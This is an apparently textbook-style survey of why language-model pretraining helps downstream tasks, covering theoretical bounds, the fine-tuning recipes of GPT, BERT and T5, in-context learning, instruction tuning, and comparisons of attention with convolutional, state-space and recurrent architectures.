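1. Replacing p\* with p changes a review's score by at most B times the total difference between the two sets of probabilities.
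2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that total difference is at most √(2 × the excess loss on that review).
3. The bound ε applies to the average over all pretraining text. In the worst case, all of the excess falls on the film reviews, where it is then 1/γ times as large.
4. The classification loss changes no faster than the score, so it rises by at most √(2B²ε/γ) on average.

The formula helps explain why practitioners get better results with lower pretraining loss, prompts that make words that indicate the label likely, and pretraining text that resembles the task. But it gives a weak numerical guarantee. With B = 3.3, ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the second term is 0.47. With γ = 0.001 it is about 15, far above the hinge loss of 1 for a classifier that gives every review a score of zero. Saunshi and colleagues describe this as the worst case and prove a tighter version for models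 whose errors are spread more evenly over the pretraining text.

The theorem also does not directly cover the usual way of using pretrained models. It concerns the full list of token probabilities, whereas people usually take the model's final vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. Saunshi and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for a 768-number summary of the predictions, the average of all token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. This bound also requires that the weights that solve the task be expressible through the token vectors. Extending the bound to the final vector requires a linear relation between that vector and the average. In GPT-2 the relation was loose, with 18% of the average left unexplained on IMDb reviews and 39% on news articles.

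They then trained linear classifiers on a frozen GPT-2, using film-review sentences with two classes and news articles with four. The accuracies were:

| Input to the classifier | Film reviews | Film reviews with prompt | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vector | 87.5% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Average token vector | 83.3% | 87.3% | 84.6% |
| Probabilities of at most 30 chosen words | 82.6% | 85.4% | 83.8% |
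| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 79.1% | 75.4% |
| Random mixture of all probabilities | 67.5% | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| (Full fine-tuning, for comparison) | 91.4% | 92.3% | 94.5% |

The third row is good evidence for the sentence-completion idea, because the probabilities of 30 words come within five points of the final vector on film reviews. But the final vector beat the average token vector in every column, which the theory doesn't explain. The theory also doesn't cover fine-tuning. It treats the network as a black box, so the first theorem would also hold for a model that only counts word sequences, if its loss were as low.

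### Text with hidden causes

Saunshi and colleagues assume that the word probabilities determine the label. Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, derive this from a model of how text arises. In their simplest version, a hidden Markov model, each position in the text has a hidden state that depends on the previous one, and each token depends only on the current state. They assume that the downstream label is a linear function of the probabilities of the initial hidden state, given the text, and that the pretrained model is a masked language model that has learned the token probabilities exactly.

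Suppose the hidden state is the reviewer's attitude, and only three words are possible:

| Word | If favourable | If hostile |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| dull | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| long | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the rest of the review makes a favourable attitude 80% likely, a perfect model predicts "superb" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5, and "dull" with probability 0.2. Subtracting the second prediction from the first gives 0.3, and dividing that by the constant 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 gives 0.6, the difference between the 80% and 20% chances of the two attitudes. A linear classifier can recover the hidden attitude this way because the calculation uses only subtraction and division by a constant.

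This works because the table's two columns differ. In general, Wei and colleagues require the columns to be linearly independent, so that no state's word probabilities are a mixture of other states'. This allows no more hidden states than words in the vocabulary, a limit they expect real language to exceed. They prove that a weaker condition is enough if one also trains a prompt, a few extra input vectors placed before the text. Then only the states that matter for the task need to be distinguishable. The condition also weakens if part of the hidden state is a lasting memory, such as the topic of a document, and the classifier uses attention. In their experiments on artificial text where the strict condition failed, training only a classifier worked poorly, but adding a trained prompt worked well.

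### Models with equal loss

If the output probabilities were all that mattered, two models with the same minimal loss would transfer equally well. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that they don't. They generated text from artificial sources, so that they could calculate p\* and train masked models until the loss was close to its minimum. One source was a random grammar, with downstream tasks that asked for hidden grammatical symbols at particular places in a sentence's structure. The minimum loss was 3.196. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on two of the tasks:

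| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, training meant to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact probabilities p\* used as the representation | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row is the most damaging to the earlier theories. A model whose representation is the list of true probabilities has a perfect loss, and its features are ideal by Saunshi and colleagues' account. Yet it did 18.7 points worse than an ordinary transformer on task A. This doesn't violate any theorem, because these tasks evidently don't meet the condition that a linear classifier on p\* solves them. But the transformer's vectors contain useful information in a more accessible form than its predictions do, and a theory based only on predictions can't explain that.

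Ordinary training also kept improving transfer after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models transferred better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points depending on the source of the text. Liu and colleagues attribute all of this to flatness, meaning that the loss rises only a little when the parameters change slightly. Text is unpredictable, so the updates stay noisy even when the loss is minimal. They proved that under certain conditions this noise moves the parameters towards flatter solutions among those with equal loss. On a third grammar task, the model with spoiled transfer was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary one by their measure of curvature, and its accuracy was 5.5 points lower.

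Liu and colleagues use strings of balanced brackets with one bracket hidden to illustrate why flatness might help. A network can find the missing bracket by counting opening and closing brackets, or by combining a large number of random features. Both solutions predict perfectly. They proved that in a one-layer transformer, the flattest solution is the one that counts. This solution also works on a downstream task about unbalanced strings. For real language, flatness is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it consists of correlations in small experiments.

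Real models never get so close to the minimum loss, but a model with a lower loss still sometimes does worse on downstream tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, trained with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero during training. The version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers, but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

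These comparisons are between models of the same or similar size. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* that across sizes, loss predicts downstream performance well. They fine-tuned 50 variants of a billion-parameter model and tried to predict which of two variants would do better. New measures taken from pretraining cut the relative error of these predictions by more than half.

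The mismatch may arise partly because the loss averages over all of the text, while a task may depend on a small part of it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes measuring coverage instead, which is how much probability a pretrained model gives to good responses. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct solution on each attempt, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one, which later training can reinforce. If the chance is one in a billion, neither more attempts nor that kind of training will help much. The paper's main theoretical result is that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage generalizes faster than the loss.

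### What next-token prediction can identify

Recent theory has turned from the predictions to the vectors behind them. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a context x and the token that follows. Under certain conditions, the final vector f(x) of a next-token model is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

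The brackets contain the log-probability of each combination of concepts cᵢ given the context, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. Wei and colleagues recovered hidden states from output probabilities, whereas here the model's own vector represents the concepts linearly. That would explain why linear classifiers on frozen vectors work so well.

The conditions are demanding, though. The model must have learned the true next-token probabilities, its token vectors must be varied enough, and the context and next token together must nearly determine the concepts. The last condition is doubtful for a concept like sarcasm because, as the paper notes, a writer's intent or tone may leave no visible trace in a sentence. The paper's experiments on artificial data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models gave results consistent with the formula.

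Wang (2026) analyzes both next-token and masked-token prediction in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*. If a model predicts accurately, the distance between two tokens' vectors reflects how much the tokens' contexts differ. With perfect prediction, tokens that occur in identical contexts get identical vectors. The error in this relation is at most √(ε/p), where ε is the excess loss and p is the frequency of the rarer token. The measure of difference between contexts can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for any token whose frequency is below ε. With an excess loss of 0.01, this excludes every token that makes up less than 1% of the text, which is nearly the whole vocabulary.

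In practice, the distances between vectors can match the differences between contexts more closely than the guarantee requires. Wang trained a small transformer on artificial text with 48 tokens, in 16 groups of three synonyms, without giving it the groups. The distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true differences between their contexts.

Wang then uses this geometry to explain classification. In "traveled to Jordan", "Jordan" could be a person's name or a country. Many other place names would fit the same position, and because they occur in similar contexts, their vectors lie close together. The context vector that predicts them all therefore points in roughly one direction, which a linear classifier can use as evidence for "place". Part of Wang's bound on the classifier's error shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. The rest depends on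 how accurate the predictions are, how tightly the words of a class cluster, and whether the predictions are relevant to the labels, so more labelled examples don't reduce it.

Even the lowest possible loss doesn't determine the vectors uniquely. Multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix A and every token vector by the inverse of A's transpose leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. A linear classifier can undo the change in principle, but A may stretch some directions and shrink others, and distinctions along the shrunken directions are harder to learn from a few labelled examples. This is one way two models with the same loss can transfer differently. Which version of the vectors a model learns depends on its architecture and training method, because the loss is the same for all of them.

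## How is one pretrained model adapted to many tasks?

A pretrained transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs word probabilities, but few tasks come in that form. A multiple-choice exam item, for example, has a passage, a question and several possible answers. GPT and BERT handle such tasks by rearranging the input and adding a small output layer, so they reuse almost all of the pretrained network.

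### GPT's recipe

Radford and colleagues pretrained GPT's 12-layer decoder by going through its 7,000 books 100 times. To fine-tune it for a classification task, they added a single matrix of new weights, W_y, which turns the final vector h of the last token into a score for each label:

p(y | x₁, …, x_m) = softmax(hW_y)

For film reviews with two labels, W_y has 768 × 2 = 1,536 numbers, which start out random. The rest of the network has over 100 million parameters, and fine-tuning updates all of them too.

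Every input becomes one or more token sequences, each with a start token and an end token:

- A film review needs no other change.
- For entailment, a delimiter token goes between the two sentences.
- For judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, neither sentence has a reason to come first, but under a causal mask only the second can draw on the other. The model therefore processes both orders and adds the two final vectors.
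- For multiple choice, each possible answer gets its own sequence, which consists of the passage, the question, a delimiter and that answer. The output layer gives each sequence one score, and a softmax turns the scores into a probability for each answer.

The fine-tuning loss has two terms:

L = −log p(y | x₁, …, x_m) + λ · L_next

The first term is the usual loss on the label. L_next is the next-token loss on the text of the labelled example, and λ is 0.5. ULMFiT continued word prediction on the task's text as a separate stage, whereas GPT does it while learning the labels. Radford and colleagues reported that the extra term sped up training and helped the model generalize, though in their ablations it helped only on the larger datasets. BERT's fine-tuning uses only the label loss.

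Three passes through the labelled data were enough for most tasks. The learning rate was a quarter of its peak in pretraining, and all layers trained from the start rather than being unfrozen in stages as in ULMFiT. With batches of 32 examples, three passes through the small RTE dataset take about 230 updates.

GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets, and several of those earlier results came from ensembles of models designed for the task. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5% at choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on reading questions from school exams. GPT's overall GLUE score was 72.8, compared with 68.9 for the best earlier system.

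GPT's clearest failure was on RTE, a task with two possible answers, where it scored 56.0%. An LSTM trained on several tasks together had scored 61.7%. Unlike GPT, it could learn from related tasks with far more labelled examples than RTE has. Radford and colleagues thought training on several tasks would probably help GPT too, but hadn't tried it. A small training set wasn't always a problem, since GPT set a new record on a sentence-similarity task with 5,700 examples.

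### BERT's recipe

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on a similar collection of books plus English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words in all. BERT Base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, about the same as GPT, and BERT Large has 24 layers and 340 million.

Each input to BERT begins with a special classification token. A separator token divides two passages, and every token also gets a trained vector that marks which passage it belongs to. BERT learns to use all of these in pretraining, because next-sentence prediction classifies pairs of passages from the first token's vector. GPT, by contrast, adds its start, delimiter and end tokens only at fine-tuning. The classification token can come first because BERT's attention runs in both directions. Devlin and colleagues warn that its vector isn't a meaningful summary of a text before fine-tuning.

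The output layer, often called a task head, depends on what the task asks for. To classify a text or a pair of texts, BERT uses one new matrix on the classification token's vector, much like GPT's W_y. To label individual words, it applies a classifier to each token's vector. For SQuAD, where the answer is part of a passage, the only new parameters are a start vector S and an end vector E. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

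p(start = i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j)

where T_i is the token's final vector and the sum runs over the passage. The end works the same way, and BERT chooses the span from i to j with the highest S · T_i + E · T_j, provided that j isn't before i.

For example, BERT might be given the passage "The film was shot in Oslo in 1994" and asked where the crew shot the film. If the dot product with the start vector S is 4 for "Oslo", 2 for "1994" and 0 for the other six words, the probability that the answer starts at "Oslo" is 0.80. If the dot product with the end vector E is 3 for "Oslo" and 2 for "1994", the span "Oslo" scores 4 + 3 = 7 and "Oslo in 1994" scores 4 + 2 = 6, so BERT answers "Oslo". A later version of SQuAD added questions that the passage doesn't answer. For those, Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to put both the start and the end at the classification token.

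Fine-tuning updated every parameter, again with three passes for most tasks. Each result took at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU machines. BERT Large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it several times and kept the version that did best on held-out data. Their GLUE test results included these:

| Task | Labelled examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT Base | BERT Large |
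|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |

BERT Large scored 80.5 overall on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for GPT. Of the GLUE tasks reported, its largest gain over BERT Base was on CoLA, and it gained more on RTE than on MNLI. CoLA and RTE have far fewer labeled examples than MNLI, so a larger pretrained model helped even when there were few labels. On SQuAD, a single BERT Large model that had first trained on another set of questions scored 91.8 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, compared with 91.2 for humans.

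### Frozen features or fine-tuning?

Devlin and colleagues also tested BERT as a source of frozen features, on the task of marking names of people, places and organizations in news text. Fine-tuning BERT Base gave an F1 of 96.4 on held-out data. When they instead froze BERT and trained a new two-layer LSTM on its vectors, F1 was 91.0 using vectors from the lookup table, 94.9 using the last layer, and 96.1 using the top four layers concatenated. Most of what the task needed was therefore available without changing BERT. The 0.3-point gap slightly understates the benefit of fine-tuning, because 96.1 was the best of six frozen variants.

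Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, made the comparison on seven tasks, using both ELMo and BERT Base. The frozen models fed into sizeable networks designed for each task, while the fine-tuned ones had only small additions. Five of the tasks gave these scores:

| Task | ELMo frozen | ELMo fine-tuned | BERT frozen | BERT fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
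| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

On single-sentence tasks, Peters and colleagues found little difference between freezing the pretrained model and fine-tuning it. On sentence-pair tasks, ELMo did better frozen, while BERT usually did better fine-tuned. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning works best when the task resembles pretraining, as sentence-pair tasks resemble BERT's next-sentence prediction. They also considered architecture as a cause, because ELMo's LSTM has no direct way to compare words across two sentences. They had given the fine-tuned ELMo an extra attention step to do this, and when they removed it, the sentence-similarity score on held-out data fell from 80.2 to 38.5. Architecture is therefore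 at least as plausible an explanation as similarity to pretraining, and the comparison of ELMo with BERT can't separate the two.

How well frozen features work also depends heavily on the network above them. With frozen ELMo vectors, the score for finding names was 95.5 with an added LSTM and 91.9 with only a simple output layer. Fine-tuned ELMo reached 95.5 with the simple layer, and adding the LSTM made it slightly worse. Frozen features' dependence on the added network may explain why training only the last layer did so badly in ULMFiT's experiments.

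Using frozen features takes less compute when many experiments use the same texts, because the large model has to process each text only once. Full fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the whole model for every task. Adapters and LoRA later avoided this duplication by training only a small number of added weights.

### T5: every task as text

BERT still needs a different head for each kind of task, and as an encoder it isn't suited to writing a translation or a summary. T5, Google's encoder-decoder transformer, has no task heads. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, turned every task into one of producing text from text. A prefix tells the model which task to do. In T5's format, inputs and outputs look like this:

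| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | translate English to German: That is good. | Das ist gut. |
| Entailment (MNLI) | mnli premise: The acting was dreadful. hypothesis: The actors were superb. | contradiction |

Even the sentence-similarity task, whose answers are numbers from 1 to 5, can be treated as text generation. Raffel and colleagues rounded each score to the nearest 0.2 and trained T5 to write it out, for example as "2.6". They counted any output that wasn't one of the possible labels as wrong, but they never saw a trained model produce one.

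The text-to-text format needs no new output layer because the model predicts the label as text, and the loss is the usual −log p of the correct tokens. It also lets one model learn several tasks. For example, Raffel and colleagues combined all the GLUE datasets and fine-tuned on them as if they were one task.

T5's fine-tuning was much longer than GPT's or BERT's. The baseline was fine-tuned for 262,144 steps, half as many as its pretraining. The model overfit small datasets long before that, so Raffel and colleagues saved a copy every 5,000 steps and used the one that scored best on held-out data.

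### GPT-3: tasks in the prompt

All of these methods need labelled examples, often thousands, for each new task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wanted to remove that requirement. They also worried that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset would exploit accidental patterns in it and do poorly on other data.

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, a decoder with 175 billion parameters, to predict the next token, and then tested it without fine-tuning. The prompt, the text that the model continues, specifies the task. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit into GPT-3's input of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights don't change, but the examples affect the answer because later tokens can attend to them. Brown and colleagues called this in-context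 learning.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Its few-shot score was higher than those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. On RTE, an entailment test, few-shot GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT Large. It did poorly on a harder entailment test, where the smaller versions of GPT-3 were no better than chance.

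Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from pretraining. An artificial task gave them some evidence of learning. GPT-3 had to recover a word with random punctuation or spaces between its letters, and its accuracy rose from 8% zero-shot to 67% few-shot, although such scrambled words are unlikely to be common in pretraining text.

For other tasks, recognition is a better explanation. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, had an accuracy of 2.7% on a task about capitals with no examples in the prompt, 92.4% with two and 96.7% with four. Two examples can't supply the other capitals, so the model must already have learned them, and the examples only showed which kind of answer to give.

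Some models copy a nearby example in the prompt instead of following the rule that the whole prompt implies. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where the two led to different answers. About a third of the models more often copied the example. Those that followed the rule tended to be more accurate.

### Instruction tuning and today's assistants

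GPT-3 performed much worse with only an instruction in its prompt than with examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suggested that this was because instructions without examples differ from most pretraining text. They addressed this with instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can carry out other tasks.

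In "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners", Wei et al. took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each, such as a request to say whether a film review is positive or negative. For variety, they reversed the task in some templates, for example by telling the model to write a review. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task. To test one type, they fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on the others, so the model tested on RTE, an entailment dataset, had not been fine-tuned on any entailment data.

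The resulting model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On RTE, FLAN also beat few-shot GPT-3 by a wide margin, even though FLAN's prompt contained no examples. Instruction tuning processed about 250 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining data.

When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, the model did substantially worse on new types of task, so training on many tasks wasn't enough. Their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, beat the model it started from on only three of seven tasks that mostly amounted to completing a sentence. For models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered performance on new types of task. Wei and colleagues suspected that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. This limit didn't last, since instruction-tuned models of that size are now common.

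Developers build today's assistants in the same way, on a larger scale. They take a pretrained decoder and train it on example requests paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows, and makes the model's own higher-scoring outputs more likely. Developers do this once for general use, and users then specify their tasks in prompts. Fine-tuning for a single task remains common for encoders like BERT and for embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search.

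### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same data

Anyone with a few dozen examples can put them in a prompt or fine-tune on them. Studies disagree about which works better, partly because many compared the two methods unevenly. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that some studies compared models of different sizes or gave the two methods different numbers of examples. Others fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the data. In their own experiments, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically worked best after about 7 passes for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models.

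The experiments used artificial languages, which couldn't have appeared in the models' pretraining data. A grammar generates strings of symbols, and a model receives sample strings either in its prompt or through full fine-tuning. The experiments then test whether the model assigns a higher probability to valid new strings than to strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

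Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought all 18 models above 0.99. Prompting with up to 32 strings gave averages from 0.59 to 0.78 across model families. When both methods had the same number of strings, fine-tuning did better for most models, though prompting came close for a few, such as Mistral-7B. Prompting was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and worked worst with tokens that are rare in pretraining. The two methods did equally well on languages whose rules differed from those in the examples, but both handled only the smallest rule change. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and none was instruction-tuned.

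Prompting did better than fine-tuning in a test that required inferences from invented facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities and asked it to choose the right name for a description. For the people in the test, the data always gave the name before the description. With all the descriptions in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had come after descriptions in other training examples.

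The training objective makes this failure less surprising. Fine-tuning on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the loss doesn't include the probability of A after B. When the sentence is in the prompt instead, the question's tokens can attend to all of it, so the original order matters less.

The gap was smaller in other tests. On made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting had only a modest advantage. In a larger set of 2,200 documents about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. Both methods did poorly on categories that had only one fact in the documents. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model and used mostly nonsense words, and prompting might have done better with ordinary words.

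These results are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues because the tasks differ. Fine-tuning was better at learning a statistical pattern from many samples, and prompting was better at drawing new conclusions from stated facts.

Fine-tuning and prompting can also work together. Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in a prompt, had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and better on many of the other tests. It takes more computation during training, but the documents no longer have to be in every prompt.

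A model can also be fine-tuned on inputs that include worked examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares ways of choosing those examples. Models trained with random examples later gained little from a closely related example in the prompt, while models trained with the most similar ones did worse on inputs that had no close match. On translation and on turning questions into database queries, varying the similarity both within a prompt and across training batches kept accuracy up whether or not a close match was available.

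## How much of the gain comes from attention, and how much from pretraining?

GPT and BERT each combined a new architecture with pretraining on a large corpus, so their scores alone can't show which mattered more. Radford and colleagues tested this by removing or replacing one part of GPT at a time and repeating eight GLUE tasks:

| Task | Full GPT | No pretraining | LSTM instead of transformer | No next-token loss in fine-tuning |
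|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 74.7 | 59.9 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 82.0 | 30.9 | 71.8 | 83.2 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 45.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 | 47.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.3 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 81.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 | 81.1 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 56.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.4 |

Leaving out pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, and replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6. The pretrained LSTM beat the transformer without pretraining on every task except MNLI, which has the most labelled examples. The averages depend heavily on STS-B, where the score fell by 51 points without pretraining. Excluding that task, the average drops are 9.5 and 4.8 points.

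The architecture comparison also favors the transformer, which had twelve layers, while the LSTM had one layer of 2,048 units. If the LSTM's token vectors were as long as GPT's, its layer had about 23 million parameters, while GPT's layers have 85 million in total. The 5.6-point difference therefore combines the effects of attention, depth and size. The table has no LSTM without pretraining, so it can't show whether pretraining helps a transformer more than it helps an LSTM.

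In another experiment, Radford and colleagues transferred only some of GPT's pretrained layers before fine-tuning on MNLI and on the school-exam questions. Transferring the token vectors helped, and each further layer added to the gain, by up to 9 points in total on MNLI. (Pretraining added only 6.1 points on MNLI in the table above, so the two experiments must have differed in some way.) Every layer of GPT had learned something useful, whereas Mou and colleagues had found in 2016 that little besides word vectors transferred to a different kind of task.

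### Convolutions and state-space models

A fairer test changes the architecture and keeps the size, data and objective the same. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues did this with convolutions in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (2021). A convolution computes a token's new vector as a weighted sum of the vectors in a window around it. In the simplest kind, the weights are trained parameters that depend only on each vector's position in the window, so they are the same for every text. A transformer instead computes its attention weights from each text.

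Tay and colleagues started from a model like T5 and replaced the attention within its encoder and within its decoder. They kept the attention from decoder to encoder, so the result wasn't entirely free of attention. All models had about 230 million parameters and trained on the same web text for the same number of steps. The table compares the transformer with one of the three convolutional designs, whose windows grow from 4 tokens in the lowest layers to 31 in the highest:

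| Task | Transformer, no pretraining | Convolution, no pretraining | Transformer, pretrained | Convolution, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 84.8% | 85.8% | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 78.4% | 79.0% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Question types (TREC) | 78.0% | 79.6% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AG) | 84.3% | 81.2% | 93.5% | 93.3% |

Pretraining added between 8 and 16 points in every case, and the pretrained models ended up within 0.6 points of each other, so nearly all of the gain on these tasks came from pretraining. ULMFiT's results are consistent with this. It was a pretrained LSTM and reached 95.4% on IMDb, though its training also included word prediction on the reviews themselves.

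All four tasks involve a single text. On tasks that require relating two texts, the convolutions did much worse than the transformer, scoring about 75% against 84% on MultiNLI and an F1 of about 70 against 90 on SQuAD. A convolution with fixed weights can't pick out the word in a passage that matches a word in the question, because its weights don't depend on the words. Adding a single layer of attention to the encoder raised the MultiNLI score to about 83%.

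It would be easy to conclude that comparing two texts requires attention, but Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining Without Attention*, found a way around it. They used a state-space model, a recurrent network without the nonlinear steps of an LSTM:

x_k = Ax_{k−1} + Bu_k,  y_k = Cx_k + Du_k

Here u_k is the input at position k, x_k is the hidden state and y_k is the output. Because every step is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the state gives the input from j steps back a weight of CAʲB. The model can compute these weights in advance and process all positions at once, which an LSTM can't do. This is a convolution as long as the text, again with weights that don't depend on the content.

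Wang and colleagues ran one such model forwards and one backwards in each layer. In the gated version, they multiplied the two outputs component by component. A product depends on both of its factors together, so it can register whether something before a token goes with something after it, which a sum can't do by itself. They pretrained four models about the size of BERT Large on the same 29 billion tokens, with masked-token prediction, and obtained these average GLUE scores:

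| | Standard layers | Gated layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| State-space model | 79.8 | 84.8 |

The gated state-space model tied with BERT overall. It scored slightly lower on MNLI (84.5 against 85.0) and RTE (78.6 against 80.5), but higher on grammaticality. When Wang and colleagues inserted distracting phrases between the two texts of a pair, the version without gates fell from 77.4% to 69.7%, while the gated one stayed at about 77%. The two versions had similar pretraining losses, so this is another case in which models with similar losses transferred differently. However, pretraining used sequences of only 128 tokens, and picking out relevant words with fixed weights is easier in a short text than in a long one.

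### Recalling earlier text

Recent recurrent layers do let the content decide what to store. Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of the layers in Kimi K3, keeps a matrix S in each head and updates it at every token:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ,  y_t = S_t q_t

The query q, key k and value v are column vectors with the same roles as in attention, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the input. The bracket erases some or all of what the matrix held under the key k_t, the last term stores the new value there, and α makes older contents fade. A later query that resembles k_t retrieves something close to v_t.

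The matrix never grows, which reduces the computation the layer needs but also limits its memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) used keys with 96 components. At most 96 such keys can be perpendicular to each other, so once a head has stored more than that, the entries interfere. All the heads in a layer together store about 0.55 million numbers, while an ordinary attention layer stores 268 million for a text of 32,000 tokens.

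Merrill and colleagues tested recall with short programs that list a series of bits and then look up one of them by its position. A purely recurrent model got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128, while a transformer was nearly perfect. To test how well models track changes, they asked for a variable's current value after lines like "a, b, c = 1, 2, 3; a, c = c, a". The transformer's accuracy fell rapidly as the number of updates grew, while the recurrent model's stayed near perfect. A hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer did well on both tasks.

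The hybrid design also worked on real text. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and closely follows the transformer Olmo 3 7B in data and training. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. Its final loss was 2.14, against 2.17 for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues replaced layers that used sliding-window attention, so Olmo 3 already had limited attention in most of its layers. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a hybrid with 8 billion parameters, which beat a matching transformer on all 12 standard language tasks, although it was behind on MMLU early in training.

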